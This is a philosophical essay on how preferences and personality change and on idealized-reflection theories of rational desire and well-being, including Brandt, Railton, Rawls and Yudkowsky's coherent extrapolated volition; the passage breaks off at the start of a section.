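Wanting to change is not enough. A study summarised in Neuroscience News' *Want to change your personality?* followed internet users for a year and college students for six months without giving them any help, and their wishes mostly did not predict how they changed. In *Volitional personality trait change* (2015), people who wanted to change a trait did tend to change over 16 weeks, but the intensive study may have kept their goals in mind. The researchers found that training people to make specific if-then plans worked, while the other kind of help they tested did not.

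Following through on plans also predicts change. In *You Have to Follow Through*, Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018) found that people changed more if they completed more of the behavioural challenges they had taken on. The psychology writer Christian Jarrett points out that this does not prove the challenges caused the change, since people who were already changing may have found them easier.

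Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly in older and younger adults*. The 165 participants attended eight weekly two-hour sessions on handling stress and dealing with other people, and practised in between. As well as rating their own traits, they took an Implicit Association Test, which measured how quickly they linked themselves with words such as "calm" or "talkative". Each cell in the table gives the average for younger adults, then for older adults.

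| Measure | Before | After eight weeks | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability, self-rated (1 to 5) | 2.86 / 2.85 | 3.22 / 3.28 | 3.24 / 3.35 |
| Emotional stability, implicit | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.25 / 0.45 |
| Extraversion, self-rated (1 to 5) | 3.21 / 3.21 | 3.44 / 3.37 | 3.29 / 3.29 |
| Extraversion, implicit | −0.22 / −0.20 | −0.04 / −0.10 | −0.02 / −0.02 |

Self-rated emotional stability rose by about 0.65 standard deviations and stayed up for a year, but the implicit measure did not rise during the course. Participants may have become calmer in ways the test could not detect, or they may only have come to describe themselves as calmer. For extraversion, most of the self-rated gain had disappeared after a year, while the implicit gain had not. The one-year figures are uncertain because only 100 people took part in the last survey and the follow-up had no control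 group.

People over 50 changed as much as people in their twenties and thirties, which is further evidence that early learning does not fix a person for life. But Jackson and Wright (2024), in *The process and mechanisms of personality change*, conclude that change is often modest and that a completely different personality is hard to cultivate. *Leveraging Personality Dynamics for Volitional Personality Change Interventions* describes the effects of such programmes as small and varied.

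### Why the studies are hard to compare

The numbers in the first table can't be used to rank the five kinds of preference by how changeable they are, because the tests measure different things and a standard deviation depends on how much the people in a study differ from one another. If everyone starts out similarly terrified, for example, a moderate improvement looks very large. So a change of 1.8 standard deviations on a spider test and one of 0.5 in ratings of kindness do not show that phobias are more than three times as changeable as values.

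The studies also differ in how much exposure or effort they involved, from looking at pictures for five minutes to changing thousands of nappies. No study has tested every method on every kind of preference for the same length of time. We do not know whether years of structured discussion would change people's broad values, because researchers have tested only brief exercises.

Many of the participants selected themselves, as the care workers did. People who dislike a personality course may also drop out. In an extreme example, all 183 participants in *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects of Therapy-Assisted Sexual Orientation Change* (Sullins, 2026) reported that their orientation had changed. Such a sample can show how these people describe their experience, but not how often attempts succeed.

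People may also report a change because they hope for one or think the researchers do. Participants in Küchler's study had paid for a course that promised to make them calmer, then rated their own calmness. In a review of research on personality change, Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues call for more trials with active comparison groups, reports from other people, measures of behaviour and long follow-ups.

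But these demand effects can't explain all the differences between self-reports and other measures, because parents who no longer looked away from vomit still said they were about as easily disgusted as other people.

### Pairs of preference and method

None of the five explanations fits every case. The kind of evidence and the amount of practice predict change best, and they predict it better together than separately. The best-supported generalization is that a preference is more likely to change when the method repeatedly provides the kind of experience or reason the preference responds to. For a food, that usually means eating it. For a phobia, it means encountering the feared thing without harm, and for a moral attitude, it can mean hearing a moral argument or someone's story. The change is more likely to last if the person practises in several places and the practice continues as part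 of everyday life.

This is a tendency with exceptions. It does not predict how much practice is enough, and for some preferences, such as sexual attraction, researchers have found no method that reliably works. Whether a preference can change also depends on the method, so the tendency cannot be used to sort values into a fixed list of those people can change and those they cannot. Disgust at faeces, for example, would belong in both groups because some methods change it and others do not.

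## Is a desire rational because it survives full information?

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid confrontation with the facts, and irrational if it would not. He also proposed replacing "good" with "rationally desired". What is good then depends partly on psychology, and Brandt spent nearly a hundred pages of the book on how people learn and unlearn their desires.

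### The test

Facts can clearly count against an instrumental desire, but it is harder to see how they could count against an intrinsic one. David Hume thought we can fault a desire only when it rests on a false belief or a poor choice of means. Without such an error, he wrote, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Brandt wanted to criticise intrinsic desires as well, without assuming any values. He asked what a desire would be like if facts and logic had influenced it as much as possible. "Desire" here includes aversions, which his theory also covers.

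Brandt calls the process *cognitive psychotherapy*. The person repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, at a suitable time and "in an ideally vivid way". According to the MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), "vivid" here means that the person is alert, pictures the facts in detail and has no doubt that they are true. The facts include everything that the science of the person's time could in principle supply. A desire also counts as rational if the person lacks it now but the process would produce it.

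Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy is a test of whether a desire is rational, not a clinical treatment. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt kept only the parts of real treatments that confront people with facts and logic. He excluded the prestige of another person, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because each could bring in values from outside. If a man gives up gambling after a doctor he admires calls it shameful, the facts about gambling may have had nothing to do with his decision. If the test allowed such influences, its results would depend on the values of whoever ran it, and Brandt could not use it to define "good" without circularity.

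Brandt's "rationally desired" is a *reforming definition*, which proposes a new way of speaking instead of describing how people already speak. Brandt claimed that philosophers could use it to make every identifiable point they make with "good", and some further points. He proposes that a woman who wonders whether a career in law would be good should ask whether she would still want it after vividly and repeatedly facing the facts about it, including the long hours. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, summarises Brandt as calling an action "fully rational" if the person would do it with the best available beliefs and only rational desires.

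### How facts could change desires

Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes three ways in which Brandt thought people unlearn desires. Two are counterconditioning and "inhibition", another name for extinction. Brandt's argument relies most on the third, *discrimination*, in which people remind themselves how the thing they like or fear differs from similar things. For example, a girl who has been afraid of every striped insect since a bee stung her might remind herself that hoverflies have no sting.

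Reflection can work in these ways only if thoughts can stand in for events. A smoker who pictures a lung tumour whenever he wants a cigarette is pairing the two in imagination. Brandt would presumably allow this, because the tumour is a real risk of smoking, but he would not allow a therapist to pay the smoker for refusing the cigarette.

Brandt thought that four kinds of desire were especially likely to be mistaken. Some rest on false beliefs. Piper gives the example of someone who wants to be a stockbroker to please their parents, when the parents care more about their child's happiness. Others, such as a dislike of low-prestige work that the person might enjoy, come from advertising or culture instead of experience. A third kind comes from generalizing from untypical cases, as when someone bitten by one dog avoids all dogs. Finally, severe deprivation in childhood can leave a person with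 an excessive desire for what was missing, such as money or recognition.

Piper doubts that reflection would remove desires of this last kind. Someone who grew up poor may feel proud of having escaped poverty and want wealth all the more, or the desire may be too deep a part of their character to remove. Brandt accepted that people may learn some desires so firmly at an early age that nothing extinguishes them, and wrote, "By my definition these qualify as rational." On this definition, a craving for wealth that began in childhood poverty is rational if it is too deep for reflection to weaken, and irrational otherwise.

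The test could also count too many desires as irrational. Almost every learned desire began with some accidental association, and in theory people could weaken any of them by dwelling on that origin. Piper quotes Brandt's own examples, including a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. To avoid calling these irrational, Brandt counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". On this definition, irrationality is a matter of degree, and only evidence about how people change can show which desires are rational.

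### Sauce, spiders and bacon

None of the experiments on food, phobias or meat followed Brandt's procedure exactly, so applying it to them takes some guesswork.

Seligman's aversion to béarnaise looks like one of Brandt's mistakes, since one bad evening outweighed years of good dinners. Knowing about the flu did not cure him, although he may not have rehearsed the fact often or vividly enough for it to count as cognitive psychotherapy. But people who are told that the shocks are over mostly go on disliking the picture that came with them, so rehearsal would probably not have helped him much. It might even have backfired, because picturing that evening vividly would have meant imagining the sauce and the vomiting together. His aversion is therefore probably rational by Brandt's test, although it began with what Brandt would call a mistake. Eating the sauce a few times without getting sick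 would have been more likely to weaken the aversion, but that would not count as reflecting on information.

A phobia of spiders would probably do worse on the test. Some of the fear rests on unrealistic beliefs, which the facts could correct. Repeatedly imagining harmless spiders also resembles a real treatment. Patients who only imagined what they feared improved less at first than those who faced it, but they had caught up by follow-up. The phobia would then be largely irrational. But Brandt did not specify where or how long afterwards we should check whether a desire has survived. A woman may lose her fear in the therapist's office and find that it returns in her friend's garden shed. Her fear would then fail the test in one place and partly pass it in the other. People also differ in how much of a lost fear returns, so two people might fear the same spider because of the same childhood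 fright, and one fear could be more rational than the other only because their memories work differently.

The taste for meat is different again, because a student can enjoy bacon without holding a false belief about it. The study of philosophy classes in California did not measure whether meat tasted worse to the students afterwards. The classes also broke Brandt's rules, since Rachels's article uses evaluative language and a teaching assistant has some prestige. The film from factory farms was closer to a vivid presentation of the facts. Suppose two students, Maya and Tom, watch it ten times. Maya is squeamish and now finds bacon disgusting, while Tom likes it as much as before. On Brandt's definition, Maya's taste for bacon was irrational and Tom's is rational, though both know the same things about pigs. Brandt would still treat whether eating bacon is wrong as a separate question.

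Whether these desires count as rational depends on how people store each response, what it takes to unlearn it, and which methods Brandt permits. Several methods that seemed to help people change are ones he excludes or ones that involve more than reflection.

| What seemed to help | Does it fit Brandt's rules? |
|---|---|
| Imagining the feared thing | Yes, if the person does it without relaxation exercises or a therapist's praise |
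| Hearing an immigrant's story | Probably, if the story contains no evaluative language |
| Watching the experimenter touch the spider first | Partly, since it shows that the spider is harmless, but the experimenter's authority may also matter |
| Touching the spider or tasting the food | Not as reflection, although both provide information |
| Winning money when a feared picture appears | No, because it is a reward |
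| Taking a drug that settles the stomach | No, because it artificially changes the person's state |
| Reading an argument that eating meat is wrong | No, because it uses evaluative language |

### Objections that the experiments strengthen

In 1983 the philosopher Norman Daniels objected that cognitive psychotherapy is too weak to remove some plainly mistaken desires. As Sennett reports, Daniels suggested using stronger techniques on these, and suspected that the learning theory behind Brandt's account was only part of the truth. The experiments support both complaints. Information does little to change food aversions, and extinction seems to create a competing memory more than it erases the old one. Daniels's remedy is less convincing, because we would have to know which desires are mistaken to decide which need stronger treatment, and Brandt designed his test to identify them.

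Sennett himself objects that Brandt cannot separate the effect of facts from that of everything that accompanies them. Some therapies present facts to patients who are relaxed or under hypnosis, on the theory that relaxed people are more receptive, so their success does not show what the facts would do alone. Sennett also asks why Brandt excludes relaxation but keeps repetition, vividness and good timing, which people do not normally need in order to appreciate a fact.

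Repetition is an especially serious problem because it can change desires regardless of the facts, as it does with songs on the radio and disgusting images. A desire might therefore survive cognitive psychotherapy, or disappear during it, because of the repetition rather than anything the person learned. Brandt would need to compare people who repeatedly think about the relevant facts with people who think about the same object equally often without considering those facts.

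The way facts are presented can also affect what people want. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, argues that people must represent facts in some way, and that different representations of the same facts can affect their desires differently. A student could learn about pig farming from a film, a table of figures or the life story of one pig. All three could be accurate and vivid, so it is unclear which is ideal. If they would leave the student with different desires, there is no single answer to what the student would want after facing the facts. The canvassing experiments suggest that this problem is real, since arguments about immigrants had a detectable effect only when canvassers also exchanged stories and listened.

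Desires also respond to many things besides facts, including conditioning and drugs, such as the anti-nausea drug that reduced people's avoidance of disgusting pictures. Sennett points out that a behaviourist could conclude from this that desires are merely conditioned responses, just as Brandt concludes that they are rational or irrational. A drug can change a belief too, but because a belief is supposed to fit the evidence, we have reason to see evidence as the proper influence and the drug as interference. Brandt needs a similar argument to show that facts are the proper influence on desires.

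Piper raises the related objection that if a desire is a settled disposition of character, changing it takes habituation, and presenting facts is superfluous. Parents who lose their disgust at nappies, for example, seem to need practice more than information. The talk that changed students' lunches for years shows that facts are not always superfluous. But it may have changed only instrumental desires, and Brandt's theory requires facts to change intrinsic ones.

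The evidence is most helpful to Sennett's proposal that some desires are neither rational nor irrational. Brandt defines a rational desire as one that is not irrational, which leaves no room for anything in between. Sennett suggests three classes instead:

- irrational desires, which cognitive psychotherapy would change
- rational desires, which it would create or strengthen
- non-rational desires, on which it would have no effect

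Seligman's aversion would probably be non-rational, which seems right. The facts gave him no reason to find the sauce foul, though he was not mistaken to do so. Sexual attraction may be another example, since no known method reliably changes it and no one reaches it by reasoning from evidence. Sennett's scheme still needs some repair, because if repeatedly thinking about vomit made someone more disgusted by it, the disgust would count as rational merely because repetition had strengthened it.

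### Objections that stand without them

Other objections would hold even if cognitive psychotherapy worked as Brandt hoped. Hubin argues that a desire's rationality depends on whether it *should* survive the facts, while Brandt's test shows only whether it *would*. He imagines an investor who wants to buy shares that are about to crash. Her desire should not survive this news, because she wanted the shares only to make money. But someone who wants tripe for dinner might lose the desire after thinking hard about where tripe comes from, and Hubin sees no reason why this should make it irrational to eat tripe before then. The diner may only be squeamish, like Maya. In Hubin's most extreme example, awareness of all the facts puts a person's brain into a state that destroys every desire, which would not show that any of those desires had been irrational.

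Piper distinguishes two ways of understanding the test. Either a desire is rational because it survives full information, whatever the cause of its survival, or it survives because the person recognises that it is rational. Piper thinks Brandt chose the first, which is open to Hubin's objection. The second would avoid the objection, but it requires a standard of rationality that does not depend on survival, and Brandt was trying to do without one.

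Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, also rejects definitions that depend on what would happen in an imagined situation. He compares desires with beliefs. A belief that began as a prejudice can become rational once the person has good evidence for it, and Shope thinks Brandt overlooks that desires may improve in a similar way. He would instead consider what has influenced the desire in the person's actual life.

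Piper also objects that Brandt's account of which facts are relevant is circular. Brandt suggests that information is relevant to a desire if it affects the desire. A drinker might read in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver and still want to drink as much as before. By this standard the article was irrelevant, so he has not ignored any relevant information, and his desire is rational. Sennett likewise describes an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends and still cannot stop. A defender of Brandt might say that this man has not fully appreciated the facts. Sennett replies that this is either speculation or an assumption that full appreciation would have changed his desire. The objection requires only that such a drinker be possible, though research on stubborn habits makes such drinkers more plausible.

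According to Sennett, the philosopher Noah Lemos made the broader objection in 1985 that Brandt's definitions count some desires as rational that we naturally think are irrational, and vice versa. Lemos also doubted that freedom from strong cravings has much to do with acting rationally. Brandt would not have needed repetition and maximum vividness if he had only meant that people should consider the consequences of their actions.

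Sennett raises a further problem with Brandt's replacement for the word "good". The philosopher R. M. Hare held that moral language prescribes as well as describes. Telling a friend that a career would be good is partly a recommendation, whereas telling her that she would still want it after cognitive psychotherapy is a prediction. Brandt claimed only that his phrase preserves every "identifiable point" people make with "good". Sennett suspects that if recommending does not count as an identifiable point, the claim is true only because Brandt has excluded the counterexamples.

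Piper also argues, less convincingly, that Brandt cannot distinguish desires that would fade under reflection from those that could conceivably fade, because both claims concern an imagined situation. But a glass that would break if it fell is different from one that could conceivably break, even if both stay on the shelf. Piper is right that we often have to experiment to find out which desires would fade. Brandt, who claimed that benevolent desires are rational, therefore could not be sure in advance that they would survive his test.

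### Brandt's possible replies

Brandt can fairly reply to Lemos that a reforming definition need not match what people already call rational or good, but he still has to show that the reform is worth adopting. Hubin reports the two reasons Brandt gives for caring about rational desires: irrational desires tend to make people less happy, and people dislike the dissonance of wanting something that does not fit what they know. Brandt admitted that neither reason works for someone who does not care about happiness or dissonance. Both reasons also fit badly with his verdict that stubborn desires are rational. A woman with a phobia is worse off whenever she avoids her cellar, even if her fear survives reflection. And the dissonance is likely to be worst when a desire persists although the person knows that it rests on a mistake, yet such a desire passes Brandt's test.

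Brandt has a better answer to Daniels's charge that the test is too weak, because vivid imagination can partly replace contact, as it apparently does for phobias. Imagination may help less with disgust, since tasting the pea soup helped more than looking at it. Brandt could respond that the food's taste is itself a relevant fact, which a person can learn only by eating it. If he allowed tasting on those grounds, the aversion to béarnaise might turn out to be irrational after all. But a bite of food provides both information and training, and two years of changing nappies seem to be mostly training. Brandt would need some way to separate the two, or he would have to allow the kind of conditioning he wanted to keep out.

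He could also say that a desire that survives full information is not open to further rational criticism. This is persuasive for tastes such as Seligman's, which involve no belief that a fact could contradict. It is less persuasive for phobias, because they usually include a false or exaggerated expectation of harm. Hubin partly agrees. He holds that a basic desire gives people a reason to act on it for as long as they have it, even if it would not survive full information, and that they may also have reason to get rid of it because it frustrates their other desires. The woman with the phobia would then have some reason to avoid the cellar and perhaps a stronger one to see a therapist.

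But this reply shows at most that a stubborn desire is not irrational. Brandt needs more, because he uses "rationally desired" in place of "good". It would be odd to call avoiding béarnaise good just because no amount of thinking about the flu could make Seligman enjoy the sauce again.

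## What would other forms of idealized reflection do with stubborn and malleable values?

Brandt judged whether a desire was rational by whether it survived reflection. Other philosophers have asked how an impartial observer would react, what a better-informed version of the person would advise, or which principles the person would settle on after long thought. Two hypothetical cases show how much the choice between these questions matters.

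Clara, a chef, caught stomach flu after eating béarnaise sauce. She knows the sauce was harmless, thinks her disgust is silly and finds it a nuisance at work. She has tasted the sauce many times since, but she still finds it foul. Victor has lived in a cold, damp flat for 15 years. He hated it at first but could afford nothing better, and he gradually stopped minding. A dry flat is now available at the same rent, but Victor says he is content where he is.

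Both attitudes are probably rational by Brandt's test. Clara's disgust has persisted despite everything she knows about the flu, and Victor's contentment does not seem to rest on a false belief.

### Four kinds of idealization

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) argues that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. According to an online summary by the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them all vividly ("omnipercipience"), and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth excluded moral facts from the observer's knowledge because it would be circular to define "right" by the reactions of someone who already knows what is right.

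Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, defines what is good for a person, A, by imagining A+, a version of A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and perfect instrumental rationality. A's good depends on what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances. The facts about A that would lead A+ to want this make up A's *objective interest*, and something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy such an interest.

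Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead.

Railton asks what a person's fully informed self (A+) would want for the actual person (A), rather than for itself, because the two may have very different needs. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines a labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. That self's wish to tackle a hard proof tells us little about what would make the labourer's life go well.

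John Rawls described *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other until they match. In the more demanding version, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. Rawls used this method to justify principles of justice. He defined a person's own good separately, as the plan of life she would choose after deliberating carefully with knowledge of the relevant facts.

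In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that an AI should first work out what humanity would wish under certain conditions. He states the conditions in one long sentence and then explains each clause.

| Clause | What it means |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | People have the facts, such as which of two boxes contains the diamond they want |
| "thought faster" | They have more time and intelligence to apply to a problem |
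| "were more the people we wished we were" | They have made the changes to themselves that they would like to make |
| "had grown up farther together" | They have influenced one another instead of reflecting alone |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, the AI leaves options open |
| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | The AI acts on wishes that many people hold strongly and few strongly oppose |
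| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Only desires that people want the process to count go into it |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The process can rewrite or replace itself |

Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point for an AI, not a definition of goodness, and wrote that the result would have no moral authority. But it is still an idealized-reflection account of what people truly want.

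The accounts differ in what they let change. Firth replaces the person's own outlook with an impartial one. Railton improves the adviser's knowledge and reasoning but asks for advice that suits the person as he is. In reflective equilibrium, people can revise their judgements and principles, while their feelings matter only by affecting those judgements. Yudkowsky lets almost everything change, including people's characters and the people they spend time with.

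### Clara's disgust

Railton's account handles Clara better than Brandt's does. Clara-Plus would know how foul the sauce tastes to Clara, though she might not feel the disgust herself. She would also know how many times Clara has tried to get used to it and whether any other method would work. If a week of some new treatment would cure Clara, Clara-Plus would probably want her to want it. If the only cure took years of misery, Clara-Plus would probably want Clara to let a colleague taste the sauce.

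Railton explicitly includes how hard a preference is to change among the facts an idealized adviser considers. Lonnie-Plus, Lonnie's adviser, takes into account how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, and Lonnie's interest depends partly on his existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. Brandt instead treats resistance to reflection as decisive, so a desire that survives reflection counts as rational.

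Railton can also separate two questions that Brandt's test treats as one. It may be good for Clara to avoid béarnaise tonight and also good for her to lose her aversion to it. Railton expects some desires to persist even after people learn that their better-informed selves would not want them to have those desires. He thinks that learning this counts against acting on the desire, even if it doesn't remove it.

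On this account, a person's good can change when the science of psychology improves. A new treatment might make it good for Clara to work on her disgust, although neither she nor the sauce has changed. Railton treats a person's good as relative to a time, which seems right because advice should depend on what is possible at the time.

Firth's theory applies less to Clara's case because it concerns right and wrong. An ideal observer who vividly pictured her disgust would presumably disapprove of an employer who forced her to eat the sauce. But whether she should try to lose the aversion mostly concerns her own life, and an impartial observer may be the wrong judge of that. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind desire-based accounts of well-being as the idea that we should not measure the success of a person's life by ends completely alien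 to her own.

Reflective equilibrium would not change Clara's disgust, because disgust is not a judgement. She can hold the principle that an unlucky coincidence is no reason to avoid a food, apply it consistently, and still gag, so she may already have reached equilibrium.

Yudkowsky would probably not count the aversion as part of what Clara truly wants. In his example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone without hate. Yudkowsky extrapolates what Fred would want with less hatred, and concludes that this Fred would be horrified at his earlier self. Clara likewise wishes she could enjoy béarnaise. But the real Clara would still have the aversion, so an AI that served her what her idealized self enjoys would make her gag. Yudkowsky can reply that a Clara who "knew more" would know about the real Clara's disgust,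 and would want her to be cured of it rather than served the sauce. This reply brings his account close to Railton's.

### Victor's contentment

Victor is harder to deal with because he disowns nothing.

Firth's observer has never had to get used to the flat, and a normal person who vividly pictured the cold and damp would probably object to a landlord who left it that way. But an omnipercipient observer would picture Victor's contentment just as vividly, and it is unclear which would affect the observer more. Firth also makes the observer a normal human in other respects, and normal humans get used to conditions like these.

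Railton expects the advice of A+ to agree closely with what would make A physically and mentally well, so if the damp is damaging Victor's lungs, Victor-Plus would clearly want Victor to want to move. If the damp is merely unpleasant, Victor-Plus would still know that Victor would enjoy a warm, dry flat, perhaps for a few months until he got used to that too. He would probably still want Victor to want one if one were available. If none were, he might prefer Victor to stay content, because wanting one would only make Victor unhappy.

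However, Victor-Plus starts out as Victor. He gains information and better reasoning, but neither necessarily undoes 15 years of habituation. Even if he knew everything about dry flats, he might see no reason to bother. Railton would accept this result. He thinks some people may be "put together" so that rather unappetizing things are essential to their flourishing, and he does not want to rule this out by wishful thinking.

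Shemmer raises the more basic problem that Railton does not say what standards the adviser should use. An adviser who wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self may simply want his actual self to suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, which is the idea Railton is trying to define. Shemmer considers two weaker requirements. The advice should be reasonable, and the adviser should be able to justify it, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. Neither requirement settles Victor's case, because "you would be warmer" and "you are happy as you are" are both reasonable things to tell him, and his sister could understand either.

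Reflective equilibrium may even favour his contentment. Victor's judgement that the flat is good enough looks like a considered one, because he is calm and confident and gains nothing by making it. When he complained about the flat 15 years ago, he was upset and wanted a better one, so Rawls's conditions would exclude his judgement from that time. Those conditions are meant to remove distortion, but here they would keep the judgement that habituation produced.

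The method could still unsettle Victor. If he thinks nobody else should have to live in such a flat, he needs to explain why he is different. But he could restore consistency by lowering his standards for everyone. Rawls's theory of justice avoids this difficulty by comparing people's shares of *primary goods*, such as income and opportunities, rather than their satisfaction.

Under coherent extrapolated volition, what Victor would want may depend heavily on who he "grows up" with. People in dry flats might persuade him to want more, or he might persuade them that comfort matters less than they think. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability in a person's extrapolated wish *spread*. If Victor would end up endorsing whichever flat he got used to, his wish has a lot of spread, and the AI should leave the choice open. Leaving it open is modest and probably wise, but it does not tell us which flat is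 better for him.

### Does the order of reflection matter?

Two fully informed versions of the same person might want different things because they learned what they know in a different order. So there may be more than one answer to what Victor-Plus or Clara-Plus would want, although I have assumed a single answer so far.

Suppose Clara-Plus vividly reviews one memory of being sick after eating béarnaise and two of pleasant dinners. For simplicity, assume her aversion follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with no influence from the surroundings. It starts at 0, and each memory moves it 30% of the way towards 1 (sickness) or 0 (a pleasant dinner).

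| Order of the memories | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, pleasant, pleasant | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Pleasant, sick, pleasant | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Pleasant, pleasant, sick | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Her final aversion is twice as strong if she recalls the sickness last. Going through the three memories repeatedly would not remove this effect, because her aversion would settle at about 0.22 if each round ended with the pleasant dinners and 0.46 if it ended with the sickness. But if each memory moved her by only 1%, the two figures would be 0.33 and 0.34, so slow, repeated reflection would almost remove the effect of order.

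This result holds for one very simple rule, and real learning is more complicated. For example, what rats had learned about a black cage later kept them from learning to avoid saccharin. A defender of idealization also has to explain why slow reflection is better than fast. If the only reason is that slow reflection gives a more stable answer, the defender still needs a reason to think the stable answer is the right one.

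Railton sees part of this problem. He notes that giving someone enough information to reveal his interests may disturb the psychology we are trying to measure, as measuring instruments sometimes do. He also suggests predicting A+ through a series of small steps, because we often know how learning one fact would change a desire. He admits that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which he calls a big "if".

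Railton also suggests that people's desires become more alike as their beliefs do, so complete information might settle A+'s desires. This is plausible for career choices but less so for tastes, since Clara and a colleague who loves béarnaise may agree on every fact about the sauce.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a related objection in the 1990s. To compare two lives properly, an adviser has to know what each is like for the person living it. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, writes that someone deciding between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness" is choosing what to become sensitive to, whereas choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream does not change the chooser's tastes. Rosati argues that an adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she would have no settled personality from which to prefer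 either.

Sobel considered letting the adviser live the possible lives one after another, but each life would affect how she experienced the next, so their order would matter again. She could instead forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end, but it is hard to say what someone with so many conflicting memories would want, or whether she would still be the same person. Don Loeb raised similar doubts in 1995 about whether full information would produce a single answer.

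Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that the objection applies only to theories that require *full* information. We could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. This removes the need for a fully informed adviser, but even a limited set of facts can be learned in different orders, and the order can still affect what she would want.

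Perhaps the best reply is to accept some indeterminacy. Lonnie-Plus's advice to drink clear liquids is sound if he would give it whatever order he learned things in. But if Victor-Plus would recommend moving after learning things in some orders and staying after others, there may be no fact about which is better for Victor. Railton allows that several options may be equally good for a person, and Yudkowsky wants the AI to calculate the spread of results and take it into account. However, idealization then gives no answer in the cases where people most want one.

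Yudkowsky's last two clauses allow people to choose their own method of reflection, but the actual person may choose badly, and her idealized self can't choose until we know how to idealize her. A method can also easily produce someone who approves of it. Victor might praise solitude if he had reflected alone in his flat, or argument if he had spent years arguing with friends. Yudkowsky concedes that different starting points might lead to different final versions of the process, each best by its own standard. He accepts this as long as the world turns out to be a nice place to live, but judging that requires some standard of niceness.

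### Why should ideal conditions count?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks why ideal conditions should matter if values depend on people's attitudes. We trust someone with a good watch to tell us the time because the watch tracks the time. Those who believe that values are independent of anyone's attitudes can likewise trust calm, informed judgements because they track those values. But on the theories Enoch criticises, attitudes create values and so have nothing to track. If Clara's disgust makes béarnaise bad for her, why should a better-informed Clara's attitude count for more?

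One answer is that a theory without idealization would give silly results, such as that milk is good for Lonnie. But this shows only that the theory needs idealization, not that idealization is justified. The silly results might instead be evidence that attitudes do not create values.

Railton's better answer is that people already care about being well informed. When someone wonders whether what she wants is really good for her, she usually suspects that she knows too little or has not thought clearly. Learning whether she would still want it with full information would ease or deepen that worry. In a 2009 reply to Enoch, *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel argued that information matters because it lets people respond to an option as it really is. Lonnie, for example, wants something that will settle his stomach, but he is wrong about what milk would do.

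These answers work well for instrumental desires but are less helpful with intrinsic likes and dislikes. Clara already knows everything relevant about béarnaise, so the case for consulting a better-informed Clara is weakest for the kind of preference that information is least able to change.

Railton can also reply that the wants of A+ do not make something good for A. He compares a person's good to the probability that a piece of uranium will decay at a certain rate. If the probability is one in five, an ideal physicist would estimate one in five, but the estimate does not make it so. Similarly, A+ recognizes what is good for A, but the facts about A and his circumstances make it good. A+ is then like the person with the good watch. This largely answers Enoch, but Railton must explain why those facts make up A's good without just saying that A+ would respond to them.

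Rosati's other objection to the adviser's authority is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and people may not care what their fully informed selves want. For example, a blunt person's adviser needs empathy to understand how the bluntness hurts her friends. If the actual person has no empathy, she may not care what her empathetic counterpart wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and sees no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

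Sarch (2010) rejects the assumption behind this objection, that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it, and argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) defends full information by treating a person's ideals as part of her motivation. On this view, a blunt woman who would like to be kinder has a reason to listen to her empathetic counterpart. This reply suits Clara, who wants to be rid of her disgust, but it is less helpful for Victor, who has no such ideal.

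A contributor to *Against Utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's work, was unsure how relevant Enoch's challenge is to coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky has a practical reason for idealizing, since he wants to prevent AI from doing things people would predictably regret. But future regret is also just an attitude, so he still needs to say why it should outweigh what people want now.

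### When people end up in different places

Even if each person's reflection had a single endpoint, different people might reach different ones. How much this matters depends on the account.

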